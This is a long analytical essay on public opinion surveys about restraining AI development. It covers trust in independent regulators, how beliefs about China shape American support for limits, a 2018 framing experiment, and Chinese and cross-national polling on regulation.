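People may want the state to make the rules but someone other than ministers to enforce them. In Anthropic's survey, respondents trusted independent experts more than twice as much as any level of government. In Diffusion's, independent regulators had the highest net rating (favourable minus unfavourable answers) of any institution, at +26. AI companies scored −24 and the AI Security Institute −8, although 54% had no opinion of the institute. Rory, who works in the National Health Service, told the prime minister that "Independence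 isn't a nice-to-have, it's the whole point."

Some of the evidence for this explanation is weaker than it looks. Diffusion's summary reports that 78% want "the AI Security Institute, or similar" to have real powers, and its full report lists this result under "independent AI oversight". But the question, as the full report describes it, was about giving those powers to the government. The result is therefore evidence of support for enforceable rules, but it is little guide to views on independence. People also tend to rate a general category such as "independent regulators" better than a particular regulator with a record of mistakes.

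Americans seem less attached than Britons to the idea of independent watchdogs. When Anthropic asked people to pick the three measures that would best ensure AI develops in humanity's interest, 29% chose independent watchdogs with real power, while 47% chose making AI companies legally liable for harm and 44% chose putting safety ahead of growth. Liability may appeal to people who distrust regulators, because an injured person can sue without waiting for an agency to act, but it also relies on courts and on laws that politicians must pass.

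People who trust regulators but not politicians must still rely on politicians to set up an independent regulator, since a legislature has to create it and somebody has to appoint its head and pay its staff. A survey could test how far independence overcomes distrust by describing the same regulator to everyone, but telling half of them that ministers would run it and the other half that it would be independent, and then asking whether they think it would stop a company from releasing a dangerous model.

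## How beliefs about China affect American support for restraint

Even a regulator that Americans trusted would have no power over Chinese laboratories. Opponents of restraint therefore argue that limits at home would be futile, because Chinese companies would build the same dangerous systems anyway, or harmful, because China would gain a military and economic advantage. In 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that people in liberal democracies should prefer his company's success to that of "authoritarian governments", and Microsoft's Brad Smith argued that America couldn't afford to slow down and let China race ahead, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a critique of this argument, describes how Washington also used it to reject proposals for a global pause, arguing that authoritarian competitors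 would ignore one.

### What the argument assumes

Suppose the United States and China can each restrain AI development or race, and an American called Ann scores the four possible outcomes by how good she thinks they would be. The scores are invented for illustration.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States restrains | 3 | −2 |
| United States races | 2 | 0 |

If *p* is the chance that China restrains, American restraint is worth 3*p* − 2(1 − *p*) on average, and racing is worth 2*p*. Ann should favour restraint only if

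$$5p - 2 > 2p, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p > \tfrac{2}{3}$$

Ann would rather see both countries restrain AI development than see America win the race. But if she thinks there is an even chance that China will restrain its development, she should want America to race. Her position is called *conditional support* because she supports restraint only if a rival country accepts it too.

Her neighbour Bill agrees with every score but one. He thinks a race between the two countries could end with nobody in control of the technology, so he scores it −3 instead of 0. For Bill, racing is worth 2*p* − 3(1 − *p*), or 5*p* − 3, which is always one point less than restraint. So he should want America to hold back even if he is certain China won't.

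For people between Ann and Bill, the minimum chance of China stopping that would justify restraint falls as they rate the race worse. Someone who scores the race at −1 needs *p* to be above one half. Someone who scores it below −2 thinks it worse than stopping alone, and so should favour restraint whatever the chance. The case against restraint at home therefore depends on believing both that China is unlikely to stop and that an all-out race would be better than stopping alone. A pollster who asks only about the first belief will wrongly conclude that Bill hasn't thought about China.

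How much people value winning also matters. If Ann scored an American victory 4 instead of 2, she should want to race whatever China did, though she would still prefer a treaty that bound both countries (3) to both racing (0).

The example also assumes that China's choice doesn't depend on America's, which may be wrong. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that a race mindset makes each power wary of limits that might bind it more than its rival, and it cites scholars who think the same mindset has shaped China's own rules. Suppose the chance that China would restrain itself is 20% if America races and 50% if America restrains itself. With Ann's scores, restraint would be worth 0.5 and racing 0.4, so restraint would be the better choice even though China would have only an even chance of following. If China would take advantage of an American pause, the required chance would be higher than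 two thirds.

### Who Americans think is ahead

Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a June survey of 3,488 adults, in which 36% thought China was more advanced in developing AI, 12% thought the United States was, 18% thought the two were about equal, and 33% were not sure. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to name the United States (17% vs. 9%), and men were more likely than women (18% vs. 7%), but in all four groups more people named China.

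Respondents who named China were wrong if they were thinking of the most capable models. In November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, ranked the newest model from Anthropic first and OpenAI's second. Both companies are American. The best Chinese models were some months behind, although Chinese companies led among models that anyone can download. Reuters reported the same month, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, that Chinese developers had narrowed the gap partly by training their models on the outputs of American ones. But Pew asked about "developing artificial intelligence" in general, so some respondents may have been thinking of factories, robots or surveillance cameras.

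This impression of Chinese strength predates ChatGPT. In a 2018 survey of 2,000 adults, the Centre for the Governance of AI asked half the sample to rate American AI research against that of other industrialised countries and the other half to rate China's. According to the Centre's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, 46% rated American research above average or best in the world, while about 53% rated Chinese research that highly.

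TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025), which Morning Consult conducted for the technology companies' trade association in November 2025, found the reverse. Of 1,978 registered voters, 48% thought the United States was "leading the race", 25% thought China was, and 25% were unsure. TechNet offered a list of countries with no option for a tie, but that can't explain the whole difference. Even if everyone who chose a tie in Pew's survey had named the United States, China would still have led by 36% to 30%. The order of TechNet's questions may have mattered more. Three questions earlier, the survey had mentioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, all American products, and it had not mentioned any Chinese ones. Opinion may also have changed in the seven months between the polls.

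Believing that China is ahead in AI could either lower or raise Americans' support for restraint. Someone who believes it might want America to hurry and catch up, or might think America has no lead left to lose by slowing down.

### How much Americans want to lead

In the June 2026 survey, 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI, 34% said somewhat important, and 22% said not too important or not at all important. Answers differed most by age, with 26% of adults under 30 calling leadership extremely or very important, compared with 56% of those 65 and over. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to give that answer (54% against 34%).

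RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) describes a nationally representative survey of 2,000 people that spring. Respondents rated the importance of American leadership in AI from 0 ("unimportant") to 10 ("critical to U.S. national interest"), and 37% chose 10 while 72% chose at least 6. When asked how concerned they would be if China became the leader, 38% chose 10 and 72% chose at least 6.

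RAND concluded that Americans regard AI as a must-win competition, but its questions don't fully support that conclusion because respondents could score leadership a 10 without having to give anything up for it. Pew's figures suggest a milder commitment. A third of its respondents chose "somewhat important", and many such people would probably have given RAND a 6 or a 7.

In RAND's survey, people who said they knew more about AI applications rated American leadership as more important, even after RAND controlled for sex, age and education, but they were no more worried about Chinese leadership. RAND infers that this worry comes from people's general attitude toward China rather than their beliefs about AI. If so, a change in relations with China could alter how people answer questions about AI without changing their view of the technology.

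CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which reports on a YouGov poll of 2,051 adults in mid-September 2026, found that most Americans think the United States must develop AI faster than China. Respondents also generally wanted AI development to slow, though very few wanted it to stop completely. Both are possible if China also slows down, or if the United States has a large enough lead to give up some of it. Few Americans believe it has such a lead, and CBS didn't ask whether people expected China to slow down. Many respondents had probably never considered the two wishes together.

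### Choosing between restraint and the lead

Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters in April 2026 whether they wanted stricter rules for AI even if the rules might cede the lead to China. A majority did. Republicans were less supportive than Democrats or independents, but more of them favored the rules than opposed them. In March 2025, the firm had asked 2,299 voters about rules that might make American companies less competitive globally, and majorities of every party wanted the rules. Republican support may have weakened over the year, or the mention of China may have reduced it.

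Many of the voters who accepted "ceding the lead" may have thought the United States had already lost it. Two months later, only 12% of Americans told Pew that the country was ahead.

TIME reported an earlier poll of 1,040 people, which the AI Policy Institute commissioned in June 2024. Voters chose between "taking a careful controlled approach" and moving "as fast as possible to be the first country to get extremely powerful AI". The careful approach won 75% of both Democrats and Republicans. The institute had described it as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States, so voters who worried about China had a reason to pick it. The institute did not mention in the question that another country might get powerful AI first if the United States was careful.

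The other polls that give figures are in the table below. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* covers a December 2025 survey of 1,001 registered voters selected at random from a voter file. AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full questions and answers from a June poll of 1,007 likely voters. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, asked its question in an undated survey before and after raising the threat of China becoming the leader in AI.

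| Poll | Choice | For restraint | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIME, June 2024 | Use America's advantage to stop any country from building powerful AI, or outpace China | 50% | 23% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Develop AI carefully to manage risks, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | about 80% | about 20% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Review advanced models before release, or help American companies develop AI quickly | 69% | 19% |
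| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Support or oppose safety standards shared with other countries | 55% | 26% |
| America's New Majority Project, first asking | Limit rapid AI development, or allow it | 66% | 19% |
| America's New Majority Project, after the China questions | The same | 50% | 33% |

Support for speed ranged from 19% to 33%, and much of the variation comes from how the questions described the rival. The AI Policy Institute's question about reviewing models mentioned staying ahead of foreign competitors only in the introduction. The option for review listed cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks as risks it would catch, while the only benefit mentioned in the option for speed was that companies would develop AI quickly. Given this wording, 19% is a surprisingly large share for speed.

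The institute's question about shared standards included opponents' fear of a slowdown "while adversaries like China continue developing AI without restrictions". Support fell to 55%, with Republicans at 49%. In the same sample, 65% supported a formal safety review when the stated objections were red tape, lost innovation and too much government control. The mention of China can't explain the whole ten-point gap, because some people who would accept an American review object to any international agreement.

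Unlike the other questions, the 2024 question about America's advantage offers a cautious option that restrains every country. America would enforce safety restrictions that stopped any country from building a powerful system. This matches the outcome in the example above where both countries restrain themselves, so people who would never support restraint by America alone could still choose it. The 50% is therefore better evidence that people want to avoid a race than that they would give up a lead.

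The America's New Majority Project survey comes closest to showing how much the China argument reduces support for limits on AI. After respondents answered questions about China, the share who wanted limits fell by 16 points and the share who wanted speed rose by 14. Because everyone answered the China questions, there was no comparison group, and part of the change may come from asking the same question twice, which some respondents will have taken as a hint to reconsider. Even so, limits still led by 17 points in a poll whose sponsor argues that regulation risks giving China the lead.

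Naming China may also change who favours restraint. In Fox's December 2025 poll, which asked a question that named China, voters under 30 were more likely than those 65 and over to choose the careful approach. In its May 2026 question about protecting the public or promoting innovation, which didn't mention a rival, older voters were more cautious. Overall, about 80% of voters favoured caution in both polls. The questions differ in other ways and the age groups sampled are small, but the reversal fits Pew's finding that older people care about American leadership twice as much as young people do.

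### Who asks, and what they leave out

*AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes a poll for the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition that includes actors, writers and musicians whose work AI threatens. More people supported guardrails and copyright protection than thought it important for America to lead China in technology. But the poll compared agreement with separate statements rather than asking about a trade-off, so a respondent who strongly wanted both would count towards both totals. It shows that guardrails have broad support, but not that their supporters would choose them over leading China in technology.

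The AP-NORC poll of September 2026 allows a similar comparison, without a sponsor that has an interest in the result. The Los Angeles Times reports that about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half thought so about competing with China. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, told the Associated Press that she rejected the reasoning "they're doing it, so we have to do it". She didn't dispute that China would continue, so she is more like Bill than Ann in the example.

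TechNet, an association making the case for a single national AI policy, found that 69% of voters were concerned that adversaries "like China" could be winning the AI race, and 67% that differing state laws would make it harder to beat them. Near the start of the survey, voters preferred a single national policy by 71% to 29%. They then rated a series of statements in its favour, several of them about China or other adversaries, and support rose to only 75%. This small rise suggests that warnings about China don't easily sway people on AI policy, though only 29% were left to persuade.

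Answers about state laws also depend on who writes the question. When the AI Policy Institute asked about the same dispute, only 16% of respondents would bar states from regulating AI, and half would let them regulate until Congress acts. TechNet's question had offered only one national policy or "50 individual states mandating their own", with no middle option.

Some Americans also see China as a reason to support restraints on AI companies. In the AI Policy Institute poll, 70% supported compulsory cybersecurity for companies that build powerful models, so that foreign governments couldn't obtain the technology, and 14% opposed it. Respondents were told that this could slow development. Export controls on AI software and hardware had 64% support, and they were the measure on which Republican support most exceeded Democratic support (72% against 61%). When the institute asked which goal mattered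 more, 71% chose keeping AI from America's enemies and maintaining its strategic advantage, and 17% chose giving developers freedom to innovate.

### The 2018 experiment

None of these polls can show that beliefs about China affect support for restraint, because none was a survey experiment. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran such an experiment for GovAI in 2018. YouGov interviewed 2,387 people and selected 2,000 of them to match the adult population on sex, age, race and education (GovAI, 2019).

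Everyone read that analysts thought an AI arms race was beginning between the United States and China. One group, the control, read nothing more. The other three each read one further message, and GovAI's *Appendix B* prints them in full:

- The nationalist message argued that the government should invest much more to stay ahead of China, and quoted a leaked memo by a senior official on the National Security Council.
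- The war-risk message warned that a race could lead to catastrophic accidents with weapons that nobody fully understood, and quoted Elon Musk on the danger of a third world war.
- The common-humanity message gave the same warning, but ended with the physicist Stephen Hawking, who said that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation or, with proper management, work "for the good of the world".

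All respondents then said how much they agreed with two statements, shown in random order. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of a race, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

| Message | People | Agree: military AI | Disagree: military AI | Agree: cooperation | Disagree: cooperation |
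|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 510 | 49% | 14% | 49% | 16% |
| Nationalist | 505 | 48% | 17% | 46% | 19% |
| War risk | 493 | 46% | 20% | 50% | 16% |
| Common humanity | 492 | 50% | 13% | 51% | 15% |

About half the public agreed that the US should invest more in military AI, and about half agreed that it should cooperate with China. The answers were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.05 across the whole sample, where −1 would mean that people treated the two policies as opposites. GovAI also reports that 29% of those who favoured cooperation favoured military investment too, which is hard to reconcile with that correlation. If the answers were unrelated, the figure should be close to 48%, the share who favoured investment overall, so the 29% probably counts only some of the answers.

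GovAI found one effect large enough to distinguish from chance. With the war-risk message, agreement with military investment was 3 percentage points lower and disagreement was 6 points higher. GovAI reports that the message reduced agreement "by 27%", but this is probably the relative change in the average score. On GovAI's scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), excluding people who didn't know, the average was about 0.62 without a message and 0.43 with the war-risk message, a difference of about 31%. GovAI may have reached 27% after a statistical adjustment. It describes the change more accurately in its *Executive summary*, where it writes that the message "slightly decreases" support.

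Even this small effect may be due to chance. GovAI tested three messages on two statements, which makes six comparisons. If no message had any effect, there would still be roughly a one-in-four chance that at least one comparison would be significant at the 5% level (1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.26). The common-humanity message had no visible effect, though it contained the same warning as the war-risk message, word for word, and differed only in the quotation. So the war-risk message's effect either came entirely from Musk's mention of a world war or was partly due to chance.

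GovAI also suggests that people who read the war-risk message were more likely to see the two policies as incompatible. Its *Appendix C* gives a correlation of −0.12 for that group and −0.06 for the control group, but with about 500 people in each, the difference is within sampling error.

The nationalist message made a strong case for staying ahead of China, but it didn't increase support for military investment. The control group had also just read about an arms race with China, so the experiment could measure the effect of a stronger version of the argument, but not how people who weren't thinking about China respond when they first hear of the race. America's New Majority Project, which first asked respondents a question that didn't mention China, recorded a much larger shift, but it had no control group.

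The same survey asked how likely it was that the two countries could cooperate on particular problems. On average, people put the chance at 48% for making AI safe and aligned with human values, and at 40% for preventing surveillance that violates privacy. An American who, like Ann, needed a chance of two thirds wouldn't support restraint at 48%. She would if she scored an all-out race a little below −1, which is still much higher than Bill scored it. But these are estimates of whether the countries *can* cooperate, and people who think they can may still expect China to refuse.

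The experiment covered military AI in 2018, when few people had used a chatbot, and did not cover slowing or regulating companies at home. The more recent seven-country experiment in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* does concern regulation. Respondents rated even the less popular designs above the midpoint of the scale, and the study concludes that support doesn't depend on a particular design. However, it compared national with international rules and didn't tell respondents whether a rival was obeying them.

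### Opinion during the talks with China

In late September 2026 the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, visited Washington and agreed with Trump to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In November, after another meeting, Trump announced that the two countries would establish "joint guardrails", but he gave no details of what they would be or when they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Trump had previously argued that regulation would help China to lead, so his supporters heard the best-known advocate of that argument say that he and Xi could agree on limits.

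In the AP-NORC poll, conducted during the September visit, about the same share thought AI was developing too fast as in Pew's February poll. If news of the talks changed opinion about the pace, the change was too small or too slow for these polls to detect. YouGov's *Americans are divided about Trump's meeting with Xi and Putin* (2026), conducted after the November meeting, found that 28% of Americans considered China an enemy, 32% unfriendly, 17% friendly and 4% an ally. Since 60% considered China unfriendly or an enemy, it would be surprising if most people trusted China to keep an agreement.

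American hostility towards China has nonetheless declined. In spring 2026, 28% of Americans called China an enemy, compared with 42% two years earlier, and the share with a favourable view rose from 14% in 2023 to 27% in March 2026 (The Business Times, *Are Americans really warming to China?*, 2026). *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing* (Kafura, 2026) finds that more than half the public, including a growing number of Republicans, favours cooperation and engagement with China.

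If fear of China had been holding back a large demand for restraint, that demand should have grown as the fear receded. Pew's measure of concern about AI stayed level over the same period, but this is only weak evidence against the idea. Concern isn't the same as support for limits, AI changed a great deal in those years, and people may have become less hostile to China without becoming more confident that it would stop developing AI.

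### How much support is conditional

America's New Majority Project also found that 74% did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an international agreement to limit AI, while only 4% trusted it a great deal. Since 50% still wanted limits at home after the questions about China, between 24% and 50% must have wanted limits while doubting that China would keep an agreement. Of the people polled, this group comes closest to supporting restraint unconditionally.

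At least 16% of the sample, or about a quarter of those who had first favoured limits, stopped favouring them when the survey mentioned China. In the Fox polls, by contrast, caution was as popular when the alternative was staying ahead of China as when it was promoting innovation. Mentioning China therefore seems to reduce the number of people who support restraint by somewhere between almost nothing and a quarter, though the polls had different wordings and very different sponsors.

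Support for restraint could fall further if falling behind China seemed real to people. "Falling behind" is abstract, and none of these questions described its consequences. A question that described a Chinese cyberattack on American hospitals might reduce support for a pause, as mentioning casualties reduced support for invading Iraq. Describing an accident in an unrestrained AI race might restore that support.

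Researchers could test whether support is conditional by telling one group that China had accepted the same limits and allowed inspections, a second group that China had refused, and a third group nothing about China. The difference in support between the first two groups would show how much China's conduct matters. Pollsters have usually asked about restraint without mentioning China, and the third group's answers would show what people assume in that case. Some of the people who told the Future of Life Institute that they wanted an immediate pause presumably pictured a pause in America, and others a pause everywhere.

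## Opinion on restraint in China and other countries

Arguments about a race with China are mostly about its government, but the Chinese public matters too. If most Chinese people opposed any limit on AI, their leaders would have one more reason to refuse a treaty. Polls find far more enthusiasm for AI in China than in the United States, but the few Chinese surveys that ask about both enthusiasm and limits find many people who are enthusiastic about AI and still want limits on it.

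### Students at two elite universities

In April 2024 Corvino and Li surveyed students at Tsinghua University and Peking University, the most prestigious in China. They reported the results in *Survey* (2024) for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute. They recruited 1,028 students through Treehole, an online platform at each university open only to current students, and paid them 3 to 20 yuan (up to $2.80).

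| Statement | Agree | Disagree | Neutral or uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale AI development should pause worldwide for at least six months | 35% | 43% | 21% |
| AI will do more good than harm for society | 80% | 7% | 12% |
| The Chinese government should regulate AI | 85% | 6% | 9% |
| AI will develop safely without cooperation between China and the United States | 26% | 61% | 14% |
| AI could eventually threaten the human race | 17% | 64% | 19% |
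| AI will one day be more intelligent than humans | 50% | 33% | 18% |

The other three questions were about students' worries. Thirty-one percent of students were worried about AI's effects on their own lives, and 49% were not. Students ranked AI last among likely causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. When they ranked the risks of AI itself, surveillance or loss of privacy received the most first-place votes (27%), and existential risk came second.

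Since 80% of students expected more good than harm and 85.3% wanted the government to regulate AI, at least 65% held both views. But support for regulation is weak evidence of how much restraint students wanted. China has regulated AI since 2021, so a student could agree just by approving of existing rules. An American who agreed with the same statement in 2024 would have been asking for mostly new rules.

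The question about a pause is more informative, because nobody had imposed one. Among students who took a side, 45% were in favour. American support was higher in 2023, when YouGov found that 58% to 61% favoured a similar pause and Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found 51%. However, the American polls mentioned technology leaders who had signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter, which probably raised support. Corvino and Li asked their question a year later, when the letter was no longer news, and the wording they print doesn't mention the signatories.

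An earlier poll by the Center for Long-Term AI, a Beijing research organisation, produced a similar result. Corvino and Li report that 27% of its Chinese respondents would pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, and another 6% or so would pause all research on large models, about a third in total. But 91% wanted a mandatory ethics, safety and governance framework for every large model used in social services.

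Students at Tsinghua and Peking University are younger, more educated and more likely to benefit from AI than most Chinese people, so their answers can't show what a taxi driver or a factory worker thinks. The survey also paid them through their accounts on WeChat, the Chinese messaging app, so some may have feared that the authorities could identify them. Corvino and Li point out that support for regulation and for cooperation with America both match the government's position. But the Communist Party treats AI as central to its economic plans, so students trying to please it would have opposed a pause. The true share in favour of a pause may therefore be higher than the 35% who said they supported one.

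### A broader Chinese sample

The seven-country experiment in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* included 2,036 people in China. The survey company Dynata recruited them from online panels in December 2025. Their agreement that AI requires regulation averaged 5.59 on a scale from 1 to 7, the highest of the seven countries, compared with 5.54 in Britain and 5.40 in the United States.

The lead is too small to mean much, and it may come from how Chinese respondents use rating scales. They rated every proposal in the experiment higher than other nationalities did, which the study attributes to response style. Their answers also varied much less than Americans' (a standard deviation of 1.00 against 1.59). After adjusting for age, education, income and attitudes to AI, the study found that Chinese support was about 0.3 points below British support, although Chinese respondents were more likely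 to give a rating of 5 or higher. Apparently many Chinese people agree mildly that AI needs rules, and fewer feel strongly either way.

Making people choose between two proposals avoids the problem with scales. When respondents in seven countries did this, those in China and India had the weakest preference for safety over innovation. The Chinese preference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.072), but it was significant without the survey weights. Chinese respondents had the strongest preference for rules written by government rather than by technology firms, and they preferred national to international rules, especially for military AI. Their favourite proposals put the Chinese government in charge, whether the aim was safety or innovation.

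The Chinese public therefore seems to want AI under state control, but it is less clear whether they want it to develop more slowly. Americans in the same study cared more about safety and less about who wrote the rules.

### Why Chinese people are enthusiastic

In the University of Melbourne and KPMG's survey, 69% of people in China thought the benefits of AI outweighed the risks, compared with 35% in the United States. The market research firm Ipsos found a similar gap using a different question. In 2022, 78% of its Chinese respondents saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products. That share had risen by nine points by 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual collection of data on AI.

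One explanation is that AI has been useful. *Where are China's AI doomers?*, a New York Times report carried by The Star, describes driverless taxis in more than a dozen cities, medical chatbots that save patients from queuing at the hospital, and leading AI models that are free to use. In the Ipsos survey, 78% of Chinese respondents expected AI to help them get things done faster, compared with 56% worldwide. The government also promotes AI heavily, and a plan from August 2025 aims for AI to reach more than 70% of Chinese society by 2027. Chinese parents told reporters they were comfortable with AI toys because the state wouldn't allow harmful ones, which is an example of proxy efficacy.

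Usefulness can't be the whole explanation, because about half of American adults now use chatbots, yet Americans haven't become less concerned. Chinese users may be more likely to trust that someone is in charge. Awareness of AI rules was also higher in China than in any other country in the Melbourne survey.

Censorship is another explanation. Wang (2026), a human rights researcher, argues in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* that the quiet in China comes from "control, not consent". Wang reports that censors have removed articles that called for access to foreign AI tools or warned that AI would lower the quality of creative work. When Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua, criticised data surveillance and a proposed national cyber identity system, the authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account. China has no independent unions, and the state has crushed most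 of the groups that might have organised a campaign. People can still complain about scams and lost jobs, particularly if they present these as matters of responsible governance.

This explains the lack of protest better than it explains the survey answers. The students who named surveillance as their greatest worry about AI were criticising one of the state's most sensitive policies in a survey linked to their WeChat accounts, so they weren't hiding every doubt. But censorship can also change what people sincerely believe. Censors have deleted posts about self-driving car crashes, according to The Star. Someone who never hears about the crashes may honestly tell a pollster that AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

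A third explanation, from an essay in the online magazine Asterisk, is that much of the enthusiasm is fear of being left behind. By the end of 1999, more than 24 million Chinese workers had lost state-sector jobs as the government closed or restructured unprofitable enterprises. Meanwhile, people on the southern coast were growing rich. Those who lost out could not stop the reforms, and many of their neighbours blamed them for failing to adapt. The anthropologist Xiang Biao calls the resulting attitude a "last bus" mentality, in which people rush towards each new opportunity because they think it will be the last. In the early 2000s they rushed to learn English, and later to learn coding. In 2023, more than 250,000 people paid for basic courses in AI.

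People with this attitude adopt AI because they think its advance is inevitable, so they can fear it and still tell a pollster that it is beneficial. Asterisk cites figures showing that 95% are willing to accept AI and 49% believe it will replace jobs. If both figures come from the same sample, at least 44% accept AI and also expect it to replace jobs.

Reporting from 2026 supports this account. Early in the year, people queued outside technology companies for help installing OpenClaw, an AI agent that can organise emails and book travel. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst in Beijing, told Semafor that the craze was "closer to grassroots career panic". Taxi drivers in Wuhan protested against driverless taxis by repeatedly hailing and cancelling them until the system stopped working. In The Star's *Sink or swim* (2026), most of the Chinese workers interviewed felt some anxiety, and one designer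 said the only way forward was to keep upgrading his skills.

Survey data from 2025 fit the fear explanation less well. Ipsos found that people in China were among the most excited about AI in the world and unusually optimistic about its effect on jobs, and that fewer than half were nervous about it. Attitudes may have changed since then, or the question about nervousness may have missed people who like AI products and worry only about competing with colleagues who use them better.

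All three explanations could be true of different people, or of the same person, but they predict different reactions to restraint. People who enjoy free medical chatbots might oppose a rule that took them away but not mind a limit on future models. People who stay quiet because of censorship might support a limit once they could safely discuss it. Those who fear being left behind might welcome a limit on everybody but oppose one that applied only to China.

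### Trust in government and the demand for restraint

Chinese parents who trust the state with AI toys seem relaxed about AI, which raises the question of whether trust in government generally reduces demand for restraint. In Ipsos's 2025 figures for 30 countries, reported by Stanford HAI, an average of 54% of people trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly. Trust was highest in Singapore (81%), Indonesia (76%), Malaysia (73%) and Thailand (70%), and lowest in the United States (31%), Japan (32%) and Hungary (33%). Ipsos's figures on this question don't include China.

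People in the countries with the most trust in government are also among the most optimistic about AI. Southeast Asians expect AI to profoundly change their lives and are more excited than nervous about it, while North Americans and Europeans tend to have lower expectations of AI and less trust in their governments.

The relationship between trust and demand for restraint depends on the survey question. The table compares the six countries that have both an Ipsos trust figure and an average from *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. The last column comes from a separate Ipsos survey for Google, which asked whether it was more important to advance science, medicine and other fields through AI or to protect industries through regulation.

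| Country | Trust own government to regulate AI | Agreement that AI requires regulation (1–7) | Prefer protecting industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 31% | 5.40 | 44% |
| Britain | 39% | 5.54 | 46% |
| Brazil | 48% | 5.28 | 38% |
| Germany | 49% | 5.30 | 37% |
| South Africa | 55% | 5.07 | 53% |
| India | 65% | 4.77 | 54% |

People in the more trusting countries agree less that AI requires regulation, but South Africans and Indians are the most likely to choose regulation over innovation. They may be thinking of threatened jobs rather than dangerous AI. Across the 19 countries in both Ipsos surveys, trust in government is almost unrelated to preferring to protect industries, with a correlation of only about 0.1.

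Trust may not explain the negative relationship in the other column either. It rests on only six countries, which also differ in wealth and in how people use rating scales. The Indian average is particularly uncertain because few people with little education joined the panel and some respondents were weighted 17 times as heavily as the average one. The study found no such link among individuals, although those who trusted the government more had a stronger preference for government rather than technology firms to write the rules.

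Trust therefore seems more closely linked to optimism about AI than to how much restraint people want. People may be optimistic because they trust the government to supervise AI, or a growing economy may make them feel better about both the government and AI.

Optimism about AI is also less secure than it looked in 2025, when the worldwide share of people who saw more benefits than drawbacks rose from 55% to 59%. Ipsos' *AI Monitor 2026* (2026) found that the share had fallen in 17 of the 28 countries it surveyed in both years.

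### Countries that mostly use foreign AI

A Brazilian law could stop an employer from using AI to dismiss staff, but it couldn't stop an American or Chinese company from training a more powerful model. People in countries like Brazil might therefore feel less able than Americans to restrain AI, even if they trust their own government more.

No major survey seems to have asked people outside the United States and China whether they think the decisions are made abroad, but their preferences about international rules offer a hint. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, people in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international to national regulation, while Americans had no clear preference and people in China preferred national rules. The United States and China lead in AI, so their people have the least to gain from giving other countries a say. However, the preference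 for international regulation averaged only about three points across all seven countries and appeared mainly among people who favour international cooperation in general, so it isn't necessarily a response to feeling powerless over AI.

Brazilians also slightly preferred that technology firms, rather than government, write the rules. The study suggests that people look to other organisations when the state is poorly equipped to govern a complex technology. Many of the leading firms are American or Chinese, so letting them write the rules would leave the decisions to foreigners.

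People outside the leading countries don't have much confidence in the foreign governments that could restrain AI where it is developed. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. Pew's *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?* reports that these answers follow people's general opinion of each power, so few respondents were probably judging its AI laws. Many trusted their own country more than any other regulator, but few countries have leading AI companies to regulate.

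Many people think that China, the power people trust least, is ahead in AI. The consultancy Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, and The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* says that a clear majority in 11 of them thought China was ahead of the United States. "Clear majority" is probably too strong, because Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China’s AI models lead the global race but lack in trust* gives the share in Canada, Britain and France as at least 40%. This suggests that China was the most common answer there, but not necessarily the majority's.

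### What people know about foreign opinion

Public First asked people which country was ahead, and Pew asked which governments they trusted. Neither asked what they thought people in other countries wanted, and Public First didn't poll in China at all. It is therefore unknown whether Americans realise that Chinese people agree at least as much as Americans do that AI needs regulation, or whether Chinese people know that most Americans think AI is moving too fast.

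Media coverage probably misleads the Chinese and American publics about each other's views. Reports on Chinese opinion often quote the 69% who see more benefits than risks but rarely mention the students who favoured a worldwide pause, which makes China seem united behind rapid development. Chinese readers probably hear more about American companies and politicians who want to win the race than about American voters who would accept losing it. Americans might be more hopeful about a treaty if they knew that 61% of the Chinese students thought AI wouldn't be developed safely without cooperation, though nobody seems to have tested this.

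She would also need to believe that Chinese public opinion affects what the government does. There is some evidence that it does when AI causes visible harm at home. A court in Hangzhou ruled that companies can't dismiss workers simply because AI can do the job more cheaply. The government has ordered companies to keep users from becoming dependent on AI companions, and Xi has warned that AI must not "spiral out of control". Semafor compares the growing anxiety about AI with the anger over China's strict Covid restrictions, which Xi abandoned after people protested in the streets.

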